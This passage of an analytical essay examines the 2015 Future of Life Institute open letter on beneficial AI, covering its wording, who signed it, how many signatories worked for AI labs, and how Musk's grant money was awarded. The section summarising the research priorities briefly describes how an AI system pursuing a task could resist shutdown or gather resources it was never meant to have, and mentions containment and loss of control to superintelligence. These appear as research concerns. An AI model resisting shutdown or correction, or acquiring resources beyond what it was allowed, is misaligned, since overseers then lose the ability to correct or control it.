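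The earliest version known to survive is dated 23 January, more than a week after the letter was published. Delegates who signed in San Juan saw an earlier text. FLI had opened applications for Elon Musk's research money on 22 January, as Galef told subscribers, so the last changes may have been made for applicants. Comparing this version with the draft that circulated at the conference would show what the participants changed, and perhaps for whom, but nobody has published that draft.

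### What the letter calls a consensus

The word "consensus" occurs once in the letter, where the signatories assert "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and will probably affect society more over time. They don't say whose consensus it is or how anyone measured it.

Neither half of the claim is about danger, and a person could accept both while expecting AI to bring only better translation and cheaper taxis. Both halves would fit in a company's prospectus, as would the sentence before them, about a "virtuous cycle" in which small improvements "are worth large sums of money" and so attract more investment. But most AI professors in January 2015 would have agreed with them too, so we can't tell from the claim which group it came from.

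The signatories recommend "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They close by calling such research important, timely and possible to begin at once. Recommending research does not commit anyone to the view that disaster is likely, so even people who thought the chance very small could sign the letter.

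The letter does not warn of extinction. Its four paragraphs do not use the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and they refer to possible harms only as "pitfalls". The signatories were bolder about the benefits, calling an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". Nate Soares of MIRI left San Juan with the impression that a consensus had quickly formed that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. He may have judged the room correctly, but the letter does not state that consensus, so people who cite it as evidence that the attendees agreed on this are mistaken.

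### The short-term priorities

The priorities document lists research questions and the reasons for asking them. A little over half of its main text concerns the short term, starting with economics. The drafters wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take and in what order, and studies of how AI might affect finance, insurance and consumer markets. They warned that automation could widen inequality "along lines of race, class, and gender". They also asked about the merits of retraining, apprenticeships, public works, changes to taxes and the minimum wage, and a basic income. Since some of these policies might leave many people with money but no work, they proposed studying groups who have lived that way, such as the aristocrats of antiquity and present-day citizens of Qatar.

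The pages on law and ethics cover self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists. The questions about weapons include whether a ban could be defined precisely enough to enforce and, if armies use such weapons, how people should keep "meaningful human control" of them. The drafters also asked how a right to privacy could survive AI systems that interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails.

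The technical pages sort the ways a system can go wrong under four headings, which the drafters turned into questions an engineer might ask.

- **Verification** ("Did I build the system right?") means proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements. Programmers had already done this for a small operating-system kernel. It is harder for a robot, because its designers know only part of the world it will act in.
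- **Validity** ("Did I build the right system?") concerns systems that meet their requirements and still behave badly. A robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can do so by emptying its bin on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The mistake is in the instruction, which should have specified a clean floor.
- **Security** means keeping out intruders who want to manipulate the system.
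- **Control** covers what people can do once a faulty system is running, such as taking the wheel back from a self-driving car.

A proof of correctness has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The first two headings are separate because the result can be bad even when the proof is correct, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. No proof can establish that ψ is what people want, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial".

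### The long-term priorities

The long-term part begins with an argument for taking human-level AI seriously without predicting it. Some researchers hope to build systems that surpass people at most mental tasks. The drafters said that estimates of their chance of success vary widely, but thought few people could confidently call that chance negligible. They gave examples of experts who had been wrong before, including Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. They concluded that a modest amount of research was worth paying for, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

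In terms of expected value, research is worth funding if p × r × L is greater than its cost. Here p is the chance that such AI arrives and goes badly without the research, r is the fraction of that chance the research would remove, and L is the loss if it goes badly. With invented figures of 1% for p, 1% for r and $1 trillion for L, spending up to $100 million would be justified, ten times Musk's gift. The drafters gave no figures, and they did not need a high p to reach their conclusion.

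The drafters needed to show more than they did, though. They argued that researchers had a non-negligible chance of building the technology, but that is only part of p, which also depends on whether the technology would go badly and whether research begun in 2015 could help. The introduction to this part doesn't address either question. The two historical examples are also selective, since AI has its own record of predictions that came true late or not at all. And insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, but no one had a similar figure for AI. These weaknesses matter less because the drafters asked for so little and did not use their argument to call for halting AI research, which it would not support.

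The comparison with insurance also implies that success in AI research is dangerous in itself, though the drafters never say so directly. It puts success in the place of the burning house, which would otherwise be an odd way to talk about a profession's main ambition.

The same four technical headings then return with more worrying problems. Verification now has to cover systems that rewrite themselves, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes harder because a formal system cannot straightforwardly establish that another system of similar power reasons correctly. Under validity, the drafters doubted that anyone could write down human values in full, because even a complete code of law relies on people to interpret it sensibly. They suggested systems that infer what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Under security, they considered building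 "containers" for systems that might misbehave if unconfined.

The last subsection, on control, has the strongest material. A system choosing the best way to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then finish the task. For similar reasons, it may gather resources it was never meant to have. The drafters recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which would let people correct them or shut them down. They then quoted a 2008–09 panel of AAAI, a scientific society. The panel had reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but wanted more research on it.

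The document's one mention of a threat to humanity comes right after this, also in a quotation. It is from a paper by Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, introducing a long-running Stanford study of AI. Horvitz raised the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems via the rise of superintelligences" and that such systems "would threaten humanity". He asked whether such outcomes were possible and what research might help. So the most alarming sentence in the document came from a lab employee, but three academics chose to quote him, perhaps because readers would accept the alarm more easily from a man of his standing.

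### The text and the companies' interests

The document places hardly any duties, costs, prohibitions or blame on companies, and its main text names no AI company. The drafters proposed no licences, inspections, disclosure rules or limits on what a lab could build. Their tests for a good policy included the "ability to avoid stifling desirable technology development", alongside enforceability and the ability to reduce risk.

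The lawsuits joke is the passage most clearly written from a company's point of view. It presents the car makers as unfairly sued for doing good, and does not mention that some of the 20,000 families might have a justified claim. The drafters then asked which legal framework would best realise the safety benefits of autonomous vehicles, taking those benefits for granted. Yet they cited work on this by David Vladeck, the former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, who was an unlikely choice for anyone trying to shield manufacturers.

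Other passages would have been less welcome to the labs. The document asked how AI's ability to read emails should be reconciled with privacy, and Google depended on personal data. It also mentioned taxes and minimum wages, which cost employers money. The drafters mentioned the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission, a new public body with expertise in robots, though they only reported it. A company might fear such a commission, or hope that it would end up serving the industry it was meant to oversee (regulatory capture). Almost everything uncomfortable in the document is phrased as a question, which companies can tolerate for a long time.

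Researchers' interests matter as well as the companies', because researchers benefit from a call for more research. Most of the commenters were academics whose fields the document recommended for funding, and its bibliography includes some of their publications. If self-interest explains the text, the professors' interest in grants explains it at least as well as Google's interest in avoiding regulation.

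The letter's mildness can also be explained without reference to anyone's financial interest. FLI wanted as many signatures as possible, from people who disagreed about nearly everything beyond the short term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligence, and Oren Etzioni, who dismissed such warnings, both signed. Any text that both men could sign was bound to be mild, whether or not anyone at DeepMind had seen it. Russell and Tegmark had written more bluntly the year before, in a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek.

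The document is about equally tentative throughout. The drafters were as cautious about autonomous weapons, which none of the labs at the conference was known for selling, as they were about privacy. If the labs had softened the document, the wording would probably be softest where their business was at stake. The evenness is therefore some evidence that they didn't, though a cautious commenter might have toned down everything.

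### Later versions and a blunter text

The magazine article and a February 2016 preprint that the Future of Life Institute links to its letter provide a further test. Both list only Russell, Dewey and Tegmark as authors and appeared long after famous people had signed the letter, so the three had less need to please anyone.

| Passage | 23 January 2015 | *AI Magazine*, winter 2015 | Preprint, February 2016 |
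|---|---|---|---|
| Small technical improvements | "worth large sums of money" | "significant economic value" | "worth large sums of money" |
| Responsibility for autonomous weapons | How to distribute it | How to keep it with "specific human actors" | As in the magazine |
| Use of such weapons by oppressors or terrorists | Absent | Present | Present |
| Scientists' petition for a weapons ban | Cited | Not cited | Not cited |
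| Named commenters | 17 | 18 (Meia Chita-Tegmark added) | 18 |
| Conclusion | AI should be "aligned with human interests" | Rejects the label "anti-AI" and gives AI researchers a duty to ensure a good outcome | As in the magazine |

The changes make the weapons paragraph a little sharper but leave the treatment of companies almost as it was. The lawsuits joke and the concern about stifling technology both remain. The new conclusion describes a duty of researchers, but not of their employers. If academics had reluctantly given way to the labs, they could have used these versions to say what they had originally wanted to say. Perhaps they felt bound to stay close to what thousands of people had by then endorsed, but more likely the first version already said roughly what they meant to say in that kind of document.

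The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also produced a much blunter text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2016), as a guide for people considering applying for its grants. Its web page dates from January 2016, but the guide itself is undated and could be up to a year older. It repeats large parts of the priorities document word for word, including the lawsuits joke, and adds a good deal. In the guide, FLI calls superintelligence "a very real possibility". It observes that chimpanzees will go on existing only if people value them more than whatever could be gained by eliminating them, and offers this as a hint of the power superintelligence might have. FLI also asks why software industries tend towards "winner-take-all" markets and whether existing antitrust law can cope, a subject of obvious interest to Google that the priorities document leaves out.

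The acknowledgements in the longer guide do not include Hassabis, George, Horvitz or Manyika. Nine university researchers who commented on the priorities document are missing too, among them Thomas Dietterich, Bart Selman and Francesca Rossi, so the absence of the company people may not be why the guide could discuss chimpanzees and antitrust law. The guide also had a different purpose, since it was meant to attract applications and nobody had to sign it. Dietterich, as president of AAAI, might have objected to a paragraph about chimpanzees as readily as Hassabis to one about antitrust law.

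## Who signed, and what a signature shows

Thousands of people signed the open letter, and people who cite it usually cite the signatures. The share of signatories who worked for the labs ranges from about a sixth to more than half, depending on the list used.

### From 70 names to 11,251

On 11 January 2015, the day the letter came out, CSER reported that over 70 people had signed. FLI then let anyone sign online. The journalist George Dvorsky wrote in Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* that hundreds of people, himself included, had signed within a few days. On 14 January, the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) also put the number in the hundreds. The total had passed 1,000 by the time CIO published *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, and 5,000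 by the time the Future of Humanity Institute wrote about the letter, some time after Elon Musk's gift.

When *AI Magazine* printed the Future of Life Institute's letter at the end of 2015, its editor put the number of signatories at "nearly 7,000 persons". In 2026 the counter on the institute's page is at 11,251, although the text further down still gives "over 8,000". The page has a misleading date, 28 October 2015, so a reader could easily take 11,251 for a count made that autumn. The magazine's lower figure makes it very unlikely that the count was that high by then. Galef's announcement, dated 11 January, is a safer source for the release date.

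According to *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review each entry. It marks a signature as "verified" if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration. These checks should catch most impersonators, but FLI does not mention checking job titles.

Nearly all of the 11,251 signatories signed a finished text, so signing gave them no influence over the wording. They had also seen who signed before them. Someone who signed in March 2015 because Hawking and Demis Hassabis had done so was partly relying on their judgement, so the later signatures are not thousands of independent judgements about AI.

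### The order of the names

*AI Magazine* printed 112 names, which the editor described as the earliest signatories, "in order and as they signed". If that were true, DeepMind's three founders would have been the sixth, seventh and eighth people to sign, and the labs would look like leaders of the effort.

The order of the list almost certainly does not show who signed first. Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, are 11th to 13th. CSER did not mention any of them on the first day, though it did mention Laurent Orseau and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who are 24th and 26th. An early LessWrong comment under the post *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* also leaves the three out of a list of prestigious signatories. These omissions are only suggestive, because people choose whom to mention in such lists.

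Dvorsky's place on the list is better evidence. He signed after the letter went online and is 82nd, while Max Tegmark, who helped draft it and had signed by 11 January according to CSER, is 100th. The attendance records for San Juan include 42 of the first 57 names, none of the next 28, and 25 of the last 27. If the attendees had signed at the conference, their names would not be separated by 28 people missing from those records.

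The names seem to be grouped, with leading AI professors and company researchers at the top, entrepreneurs further down, and then the staff of MIRI and FHI. The Future of Life Institute lists the first 85 names in the same order on its own page under the heading "Prominent Signatories", which is more accurate than the magazine's description. Whoever arranged the names evidently thought the labs' founders would impress readers. The order made the labs' support more visible than their numbers would have, but it does not show that they signed first.

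AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) gives the letter's original web address. An archived copy of that page from the second week of January 2015 would be the best way to find out who signed when.

### Counting the lab employees

The classification below follows the same rules as the count of attendees. Hinton is therefore counted under Google despite his post at Toronto, and Joscha Bach is counted under "other companies" although he signed under MIT.

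| Main job in January 2015 | People | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Google, apart from DeepMind | 8 | Agüera y Arcas, Choi, Crossan, Debic, Hinton, Norvig, Sutskever, Vanhoucke |
| DeepMind | 7 | Back, Grewe, Hassabis, Legg, Orseau, Schaul, Suleyman |
| IBM | 2 | Banavar, Booch |
| Microsoft | 2 | Bishop, Horvitz |
| Vicarious | 2 | George, Phoenix |
| Facebook | 1 | LeCun |
| Narrow count | 22 of 112 (20%) | |
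| Other companies, investment firms and consultancies | 15 | Bach, Blondeau, Hodjat, Mallah, Manyika, Musk, Nosek, Putman, Reed, Stone, Straubel, VanDevender, Vassar, Witbrock, Wozniak |
| Wide count | 37 of 112 (33%) | |
| Existential-risk organisations | 15 | Mostly FHI and MIRI |
| Universities and public research institutes | 53 | |
| Other organisations, or no clear employer | 7 | Anders, Dvorsky, Etzioni, Goertzel, Harris, Jacobstein, Omohundro |

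Some signatories could be classified differently, but none of these choices matters much. Moving Hinton to the universities would lower the narrow count to 21, or 19%. Cycorp, which employed Michael Witbrock, and Sentient Technologies, the firm of Babak Hodjat and Antoine Blondeau, were smaller AI companies that a stricter reader might call labs. Adding those three men and Richard Mallah of Cambridge Semantics would raise the narrow count to 26, or 23%. Steve Wozniak signed as "cofounder of Apple", which describes something he did in the 1970s, and leaving him out would make the wide count 36.

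The choice of list matters far more.

| List | Names | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credited authors in *AI Magazine* | 10 | 6 (60%) | 6 (60%) |
| Names on the magazine's first page | 16 | 10 (63%) | 10 (63%) |
| Probable signatories on 11 January | 71 | 12 (17%) | 21 (30%) |
| Names on FLI's web page | 86 | 20 (23%) | 32 (37%) |
| All names in the magazine | 112 | 22 (20%) | 37 (33%) |

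Anyone who relied on the magazine's mistaken citation for the Future of Life Institute's letter, or who looked at only the first printed page, would think that most of the support came from industry.

The row for 11 January is a reconstruction. Of the 112 people, 67 are in the attendance records. Eric Horvitz, Peter Norvig, Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees are not, but CSER included them among the first signatories. That makes 71, which fits "over 70". The reconstructed list also fits CSER's description of the lab employees, who were Horvitz, the two founders of Vicarious, the three founders of DeepMind and "a half-dozen other staff from Google", or 12 people. Some of the 67 may have signed a few days later, but the match is close enough to suggest that the first signatories were roughly the conference attendees plus a few famous people who weren't there. Lab employees made up 17% of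 that first list and 15% of the 84 people in the attendance records.

If the reconstruction is right, the labs had 10 of the other 41 names (24%), so they became somewhat more prominent after the release. This is weak evidence about the thousands of signatories whose names the magazine did not print. Its editor said they included filmmakers and health-care professionals, and the labs' share of all 7,000 signatories was probably much lower than 20%.

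### Who signed without attending, and who attended without signing

Comparing the magazine's list with the two attendance records (the Future of Life Institute's biographies and the caption to its group photograph) gives three groups of people.

| Group | People | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended and signed | 67 | 10 (15%) | 19 (28%) |
| Signed, but in neither attendance record | 45 | 12 (27%) | 18 (40%) |
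| Attended, but not on the magazine's list | 17 | 3 (18%) | At least 5 (29%) |

The lab employees in San Juan signed the letter at about the same rate as the other attendees. Ten of the 13 are on the list (77%), compared with 57 of the other 71 (80%). These figures make it hard to argue that the labs were unusually keen on the letter or wary of it.

The absentees who signed include LeCun, Hinton and Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president at IBM Research. Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, is another, but the table omits him because he is listed only on FLI's page and not in the magazine. Nobody from Facebook, IBM or NVIDIA is known to have attended the conference or is named as a commenter on the priorities document. The signatures from these companies are therefore good evidence that senior people in industry liked the finished letter, but not that industry had shaped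 it. This does not apply to Horvitz and Norvig, who were both on the organising committee.

The letter can fairly be criticized for weak demands, since researchers at so many companies were happy to sign it. If LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, could sign without asking for any changes, the letter can't have been much of a threat to Facebook. But his approval doesn't show whether the professors would have demanded more without the labs, which is the test of independence.

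The 17 attendees missing from the magazine include three Google employees: Kent Walker, the general counsel; Betsy Masiello, from public policy; and Nancy Chang, who worked on language. Three speakers, Richard Sutton, Andrew McAfee and David Vladeck, are also missing, as is the economist Robin Hanson. These absences could be read as refusals, particularly those of Walker, whose job was to be careful about what Google's name appeared on, and Vladeck, a former consumer protection official.

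But the magazine printed fewer than one in sixty of the signatories, and any of the 17 could be among the rest. Susan Young is also missing, and she was one of the conference's local organisers, so her absence is more likely an oversight than a protest. Only FLI's complete list could show whether the 17 signed, and until someone checks it, we can say only that they are not known to have signed. Even if they didn't sign, that wouldn't show why, since some people never sign open letters.

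### Whether any company signed

Every entry on the magazine's list and on FLI's page is a person, usually with a job title, and the magazine's editor referred to the signatories as "persons". Griffin (2015) correctly described the company signatories as "prominent employees" in *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers*, published in the week of the letter. It is therefore wrong to say that "Google signed the 2015 letter", even though 15 people from Google are on the list.

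Some signatures are better evidence of a company's position than others. Both founders of Vicarious signed, and a start-up's views are usually those of its founders. All three founders of DeepMind also signed, but Google owned DeepMind by then, and they could not commit Google. Nobody on either list signed as chief executive of Google, Facebook, Microsoft or IBM. Of the seven Google employees from outside DeepMind who went to San Juan, four are on the magazine's list, including Charina Choi, who led executive communications for research. Walker, who had more authority to speak for Google than any of those four, is not on the list.

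The employees may have asked their managers for permission, or the managers may have asked them to sign, and the lists would not show either. The magazine did not add the usual note that employers are named only for identification. Most employers would probably not have minded seeing their names beside Hawking's on a letter in favour of beneficial technology. These signatures would have suited a company that wanted credit for the letter without taking on any obligation, but the lists would look the same if the companies had paid no attention and a few dozen employees had simply agreed with the text.

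### What the signatories agreed to

Signing did not oblige anyone to do anything, since the signatories only recommended more research. A DeepMind engineer could sign and continue the same work without breaking any promise.

Some journalists read the letter as a pledge or a call for oversight. The BBC headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* is wrong because the letter contains no pledge and its signatories wanted AI research expanded in a particular direction, not restrained. In CNET's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, Statt (2015) described a pledge to "safely and carefully coordinate progress". Dvorsky thought the signatories were calling for "responsible oversight", a phrase that is not in the letter either.

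AFP came closer when it reported that the signatories thought certain concerns "deserve further research". But the concerns it listed, such as autonomous weapons and losing control of AI systems, come from the priorities document. The letter cites that document only for examples, so people could sign without endorsing every question in it or even reading all twelve pages.

Someone who signed the letter may also have been more worried about AI than its wording indicates. Hawking, Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek all signed. In an article they wrote together the year before, quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015), they suggested that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". That article is better evidence that the four took the danger seriously than the letter, which shows only that they also supported a much weaker statement.

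### Two sceptics who signed

Oren Etzioni, who dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex", is 15th on the list. Khatchadourian, writing in November 2015, dated the remark to "last summer", so Etzioni probably made it several months after signing. The remark is consistent with his signature, since someone can want research into making software follow instructions and still think that the talk of extinction is silly.

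LeCun has since become one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis are at the top of the list of signatories. LeCun did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out at the time. The three men whose names appeared next to each other on the 2015 list were thus divided over a text that mentioned extinction. This shows how much disagreement the earlier wording could accommodate, though it does not establish what any of them believed in January 2015, since people can change their minds in eight years.

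A signature on a mild letter is weak evidence of belief in existential risk. Suppose that half of all AI researchers are worried about extinction, and that 80% of the worried and 60% of the unworried sign such a letter when shown it. The chance that a given signatory is worried is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, barely more than the 50% for all researchers. If the letter is about extinction, and 80% of the worried but only 5% of the unworried sign it, the chance rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. These figures are invented, and the true ones for the 2015 letter are unknown.

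The signatures do not seem to have reflected a general change of mind in the field. Ten months after the letter came out, when thousands had signed it, Khatchadourian reported that many prominent AI researchers still found Nick Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction from more immediate problems. At Microsoft, Horvitz and Christopher Bishop had signed the letter, while their colleague Jaron Lanier was among the critics Khatchadourian interviewed.

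## Money and jobs that linked the participants to the labs

A participant who had money or a job from a lab, or hoped for either, had a reason to keep the lab happy. We need to put these links in date order, because only a payment or job that came before the letter, or that somebody already expected in January 2015, can have affected what people agreed to.

### Who paid for the conference

On its conference page, the Future of Life Institute credits "funding and organizational support" to Jaan Tallinn, itself and CSER, without separating the two. In the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the organisers thank Tallinn for having "single handedly funded" the meeting. CSER (2015) had given the same account four days after the letter came out.

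FLI doesn't give the cost of the Puerto Rico conference, but 5% of the $2.9 million it spent in 2015 went on conferences, mainly that one. This suggests that the conference cost up to about $145,000, or some $1,800 for each of the 79 participants FLI counted. The total could be higher if FLI paid some of the bills in 2014.

No lab is known to have paid for the conference. Some of Tallinn's money may have come from Google, since he was an investor in DeepMind when Google bought it, but he was already rich from Skype and could have paid for the hotel without it. FLI thanks four other early donors by name, all of them individuals, including the writer Sam Harris, who appears in the group photograph.

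### Shares in DeepMind and Vicarious

Investments are harder to trace than donations. At least five participants had put money into DeepMind or Vicarious, or worked for a fund that had. None of their biographies in the Future of Life Institute's booklet mentions the connection. The omissions were not necessarily concealment, because the biographies are short and many of the delegates probably already knew about Tallinn's and Musk's investments.

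| Participant | DeepMind (Google bought it in January 2014) | Vicarious (independent in January 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Early investor | None known |
| Musk | Investor | Investor from 2014 |
| Nosek and VanDevender, of Founders Fund | The fund invested, and Nosek joined the board | The fund invested |
| Poggio | His CV lists it among companies he helped to start or invested in | None known |
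| Chandaria | Later an adviser, with no confirmed stake | None known |
| Lempel, an adviser to the foundation Good Ventures | None known | The foundation led a funding round in 2012 |

These entries rely on the investors' own statements and on press reports of the funding rounds. Companies House, the British company register, should have firmer evidence about DeepMind, which had to file details of its shareholders there.

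By January 2015 the DeepMind investments had ended, and the former investors no longer stood to gain much if the company did well. The Vicarious investments lasted until 2022, when a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet, bought the start-up. Musk and Founders Fund therefore had a financial interest in one of the labs at the conference, while Tallinn and Poggio, as far as anyone knows, did not.

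An owner of Vicarious shares would have liked the letter's sentences about steady progress and large sums of money, and its lack of a call for licences, but so would nearly everyone else. Musk's stake also looks small beside his gift. He was one of several investors in a round of about $40 million, and he promised FLI a quarter of that sum. In a television interview in June 2014, he said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not for a return.

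Musk and Luke Nosek may even have been hostile to Google's AI plans. In court papers from 2024, Musk claimed that the two had tried to raise money to buy DeepMind to stop Google from acquiring it. He was suing OpenAI at the time and had an interest in appearing far-sighted. But if his account is right, two of the investors in San Juan saw Google, the largest lab there, as a danger and were unlikely to speak for it.

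### Older ties between academics and the labs

Some professors had links to the labs that did not involve shares. Richard Sutton, a prominent speaker in San Juan, had perhaps the closest. When DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017 with Sutton as one of its leaders, Demis Hassabis said Sutton had become the company's first adviser seven years earlier. He also said DeepMind had helped fund doctoral students in Sutton's department for some years. Sutton is not known to have signed the letter.

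Tomaso Poggio had hosted Hassabis as a visiting neuroscientist at MIT. Stuart Russell, the letter's most senior drafter, had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Its first edition came out in 1995, before Google existed. Tom Mitchell sat on the standing committee of the long-running Stanford study of AI, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife had funded privately.

Such connections are ordinary in a small field, but they mean a professor could like someone at a lab, and even owe him something, without working there. Counting participants by employer misses this.

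The existential-risk organisations depended on donations. According to his biography, Tallinn supported FHI, MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute as well as FLI and CSER. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, had been one of MIRI's largest donors. Daniel Dewey, another of the letter's drafters, held a fellowship named after Alexander Tamas, a technology investor and former partner at DST Global, which had invested early in Facebook. FHI also had a joint project on systemic risk with the insurer Amlin.

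DeepMind and the people who warned about AI therefore had some of the same backers, including Tallinn and Thiel. A sceptic might suspect that these investors funded the warnings to promote DeepMind, but this is unlikely. Neither needed MIRI to advertise the company, and MIRI's main message was that companies like DeepMind might build something nobody could control. The shared backers may have helped the two groups meet and stay on polite terms, which is a real form of influence but doesn't show that either group determined the other's opinions.

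### When Musk decided to give

Musk also had formal ties to the organisers. CSER called him a "CSER advisor" when it announced his gift, and he was on FLI's scientific advisory board.

Musk said he was giving because of the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) statement of 15 January, adding that he agreed with them and was "today committing" the $10 million. Siegel (2015) reproduced the statement on the robotics site Robohub in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. FLI repeated that the "widespread agreement" among the signatories had moved him when it announced the grants that summer in *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

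If this is accurate, the first signatures came before the money, so the money can't have bought them. But FLI has also counted the announcement of the gift among the "three big results of the conference", and the study guide to Max Tegmark's book places the announcement at the conference too.

Musk and FLI were probably discussing the gift before 15 January. Musk had been in San Juan with these researchers, so he could learn their views without a list of signatories. A week after the announcement, FLI was already taking applications for about $6 million of the money. FLI could have arranged the grants programme in that week, but earlier discussions would have made it easier. None of this shows that Musk had decided by the time delegates signed, or that they knew about it if he had.

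Most signatories signed after the gift was public. An AI professor who signed in February was calling for more research knowing that money for it existed and that he could apply. That is no reason to think he was insincere, but signatures from before the announcement are better evidence of what people thought before anyone had publicly offered funding.

### How FLI awarded the grants

Open Philanthropy, which paid for part of the programme, has published the fullest account of how it worked. Open Philanthropy was then a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI could use no more than $6 million of Musk's money in the first round and had to spread it over three years at $2 million a year. This made it almost impossible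 to spend the whole budget if any winning project lasted only one or two years.

CSER described the programme as open to applications globally and didn't mention employers. It said most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics. Open Philanthropy valued the programme because it was the first to seek "mainstream academic work on the subject". FLI also capped overheads at 15%, and some applicants were unsure whether to negotiate this with their institutions. No company researcher led a winning project, whether or not companies could have applied.

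Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, asking for $105 million in total. FLI doesn't name its 16 reviewers in its annual report, so we can't tell from the report whether any of them worked for a lab. Howie Lempel, who had been in San Juan, read the first-round applications for Open Philanthropy with help from Dario Amodei, one of its technical advisers. Amodei was then a researcher at Baidu and later co-founded Anthropic. This is the clearest link between a lab employee and the grants, but Amodei was advising a second funder months after the letter, and the money didn't come from Baidu.

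After that first reading, Open Philanthropy thought that $6 million would leave too many promising proposals without funding. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its staff attended the panel meeting in late June, and it decided to contribute $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined total of $7,186,000. FLI announced the 37 awards on 1 July.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the choices but had some complaints. It found fewer very strong proposals than FLI had led it to expect. FLI had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and three of the awards were for between $98,000 and $100,000. Some strong applicants withdrew between rounds, which may partly explain why deep learning was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. The labs were spending most heavily on deep learning, so they evidently didn't steer this money towards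 their own speciality.

### Who won

Published totals for the 37 awards range from $6.5 million in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* to $7.1 million in the institute's annual report. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, an average of about $181,000. The following count comes from comparing the lead researchers with the conference biographies.

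| Lead researchers | Awards | Sum | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| In San Juan | 14 | $3,574,167 | 53% |
| Not in San Juan | 23 | $3,130,663 | 47% |
| All | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |
| Members of the conference's organising committee | 3 | $642,677 | 10% |
| Lab employees | 0 | $0 | 0% |

The 14 are Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano, Thomas Dietterich, Owain Evans, Benja Fallenstein, Katja Grace, David Parkes, Heather Roff, Francesca Rossi, Russell, Bart Selman, Jacob Steinhardt, Wendell Wallach and Adrian Weller. The three from the organising committee are Rossi, Russell and Selman.

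A single $1.5 million award to Bostrom for a research centre makes up much of the attendees' share of the money. Without it, their share falls to 40%. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes the award as a joint grant to FHI and CSER and the largest in the programme. The signatories are harder to count because the printed list includes so few of them, but at least one winner who wasn't at the conference did sign: Daniel Weld of the University of Washington, who received $200,000.

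Attendees won grants at a much higher rate than other applicants. Universities and existential-risk organisations sent 49 people to San Juan. Even if all 49 applied as lead researchers, 29% of them won, compared with about 9% of the remaining applicants. The real gap was probably wider, as some of the 49 surely didn't apply. The gap is only somewhat suspicious, because FLI had invited people who already worked on these subjects and should therefore write better proposals about them.

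The conflicts of interest are more troubling. Russell and Rossi sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and received the two largest project grants, $342,727 and $275,000. Russell had also helped draft the priorities document, which set out the research that applicants should propose. Dewey, who drafted it with him, helped FLI run the competition while employed by FHI, which shared the largest award of all. CSER also shared that award. Musk was one of CSER's advisers, and Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI.

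Open Philanthropy disclosed many ties of its own, including that MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. His predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a GiveWell analyst. MIRI's two grant winners, Fallenstein and Grace, received a total of $299,310.

Open Philanthropy, which had read the proposals, judged that the panel had consistently chosen them on quality, though Open Philanthropy was also defending its own decision to contribute. Even if the panel was fair, the winners had a financial interest in more research on AI safety, the cause that the letter promoted, whoever paid for it. All the winners were at universities or non-profit organisations.

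Grace, who disputes that AI executives invented the fear, also won a grant. According to *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015), her $49,310, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Musk had started the programme that funded her work, but a 2015 grant can't have given her views she already held.

### Musk's money and the labs' money

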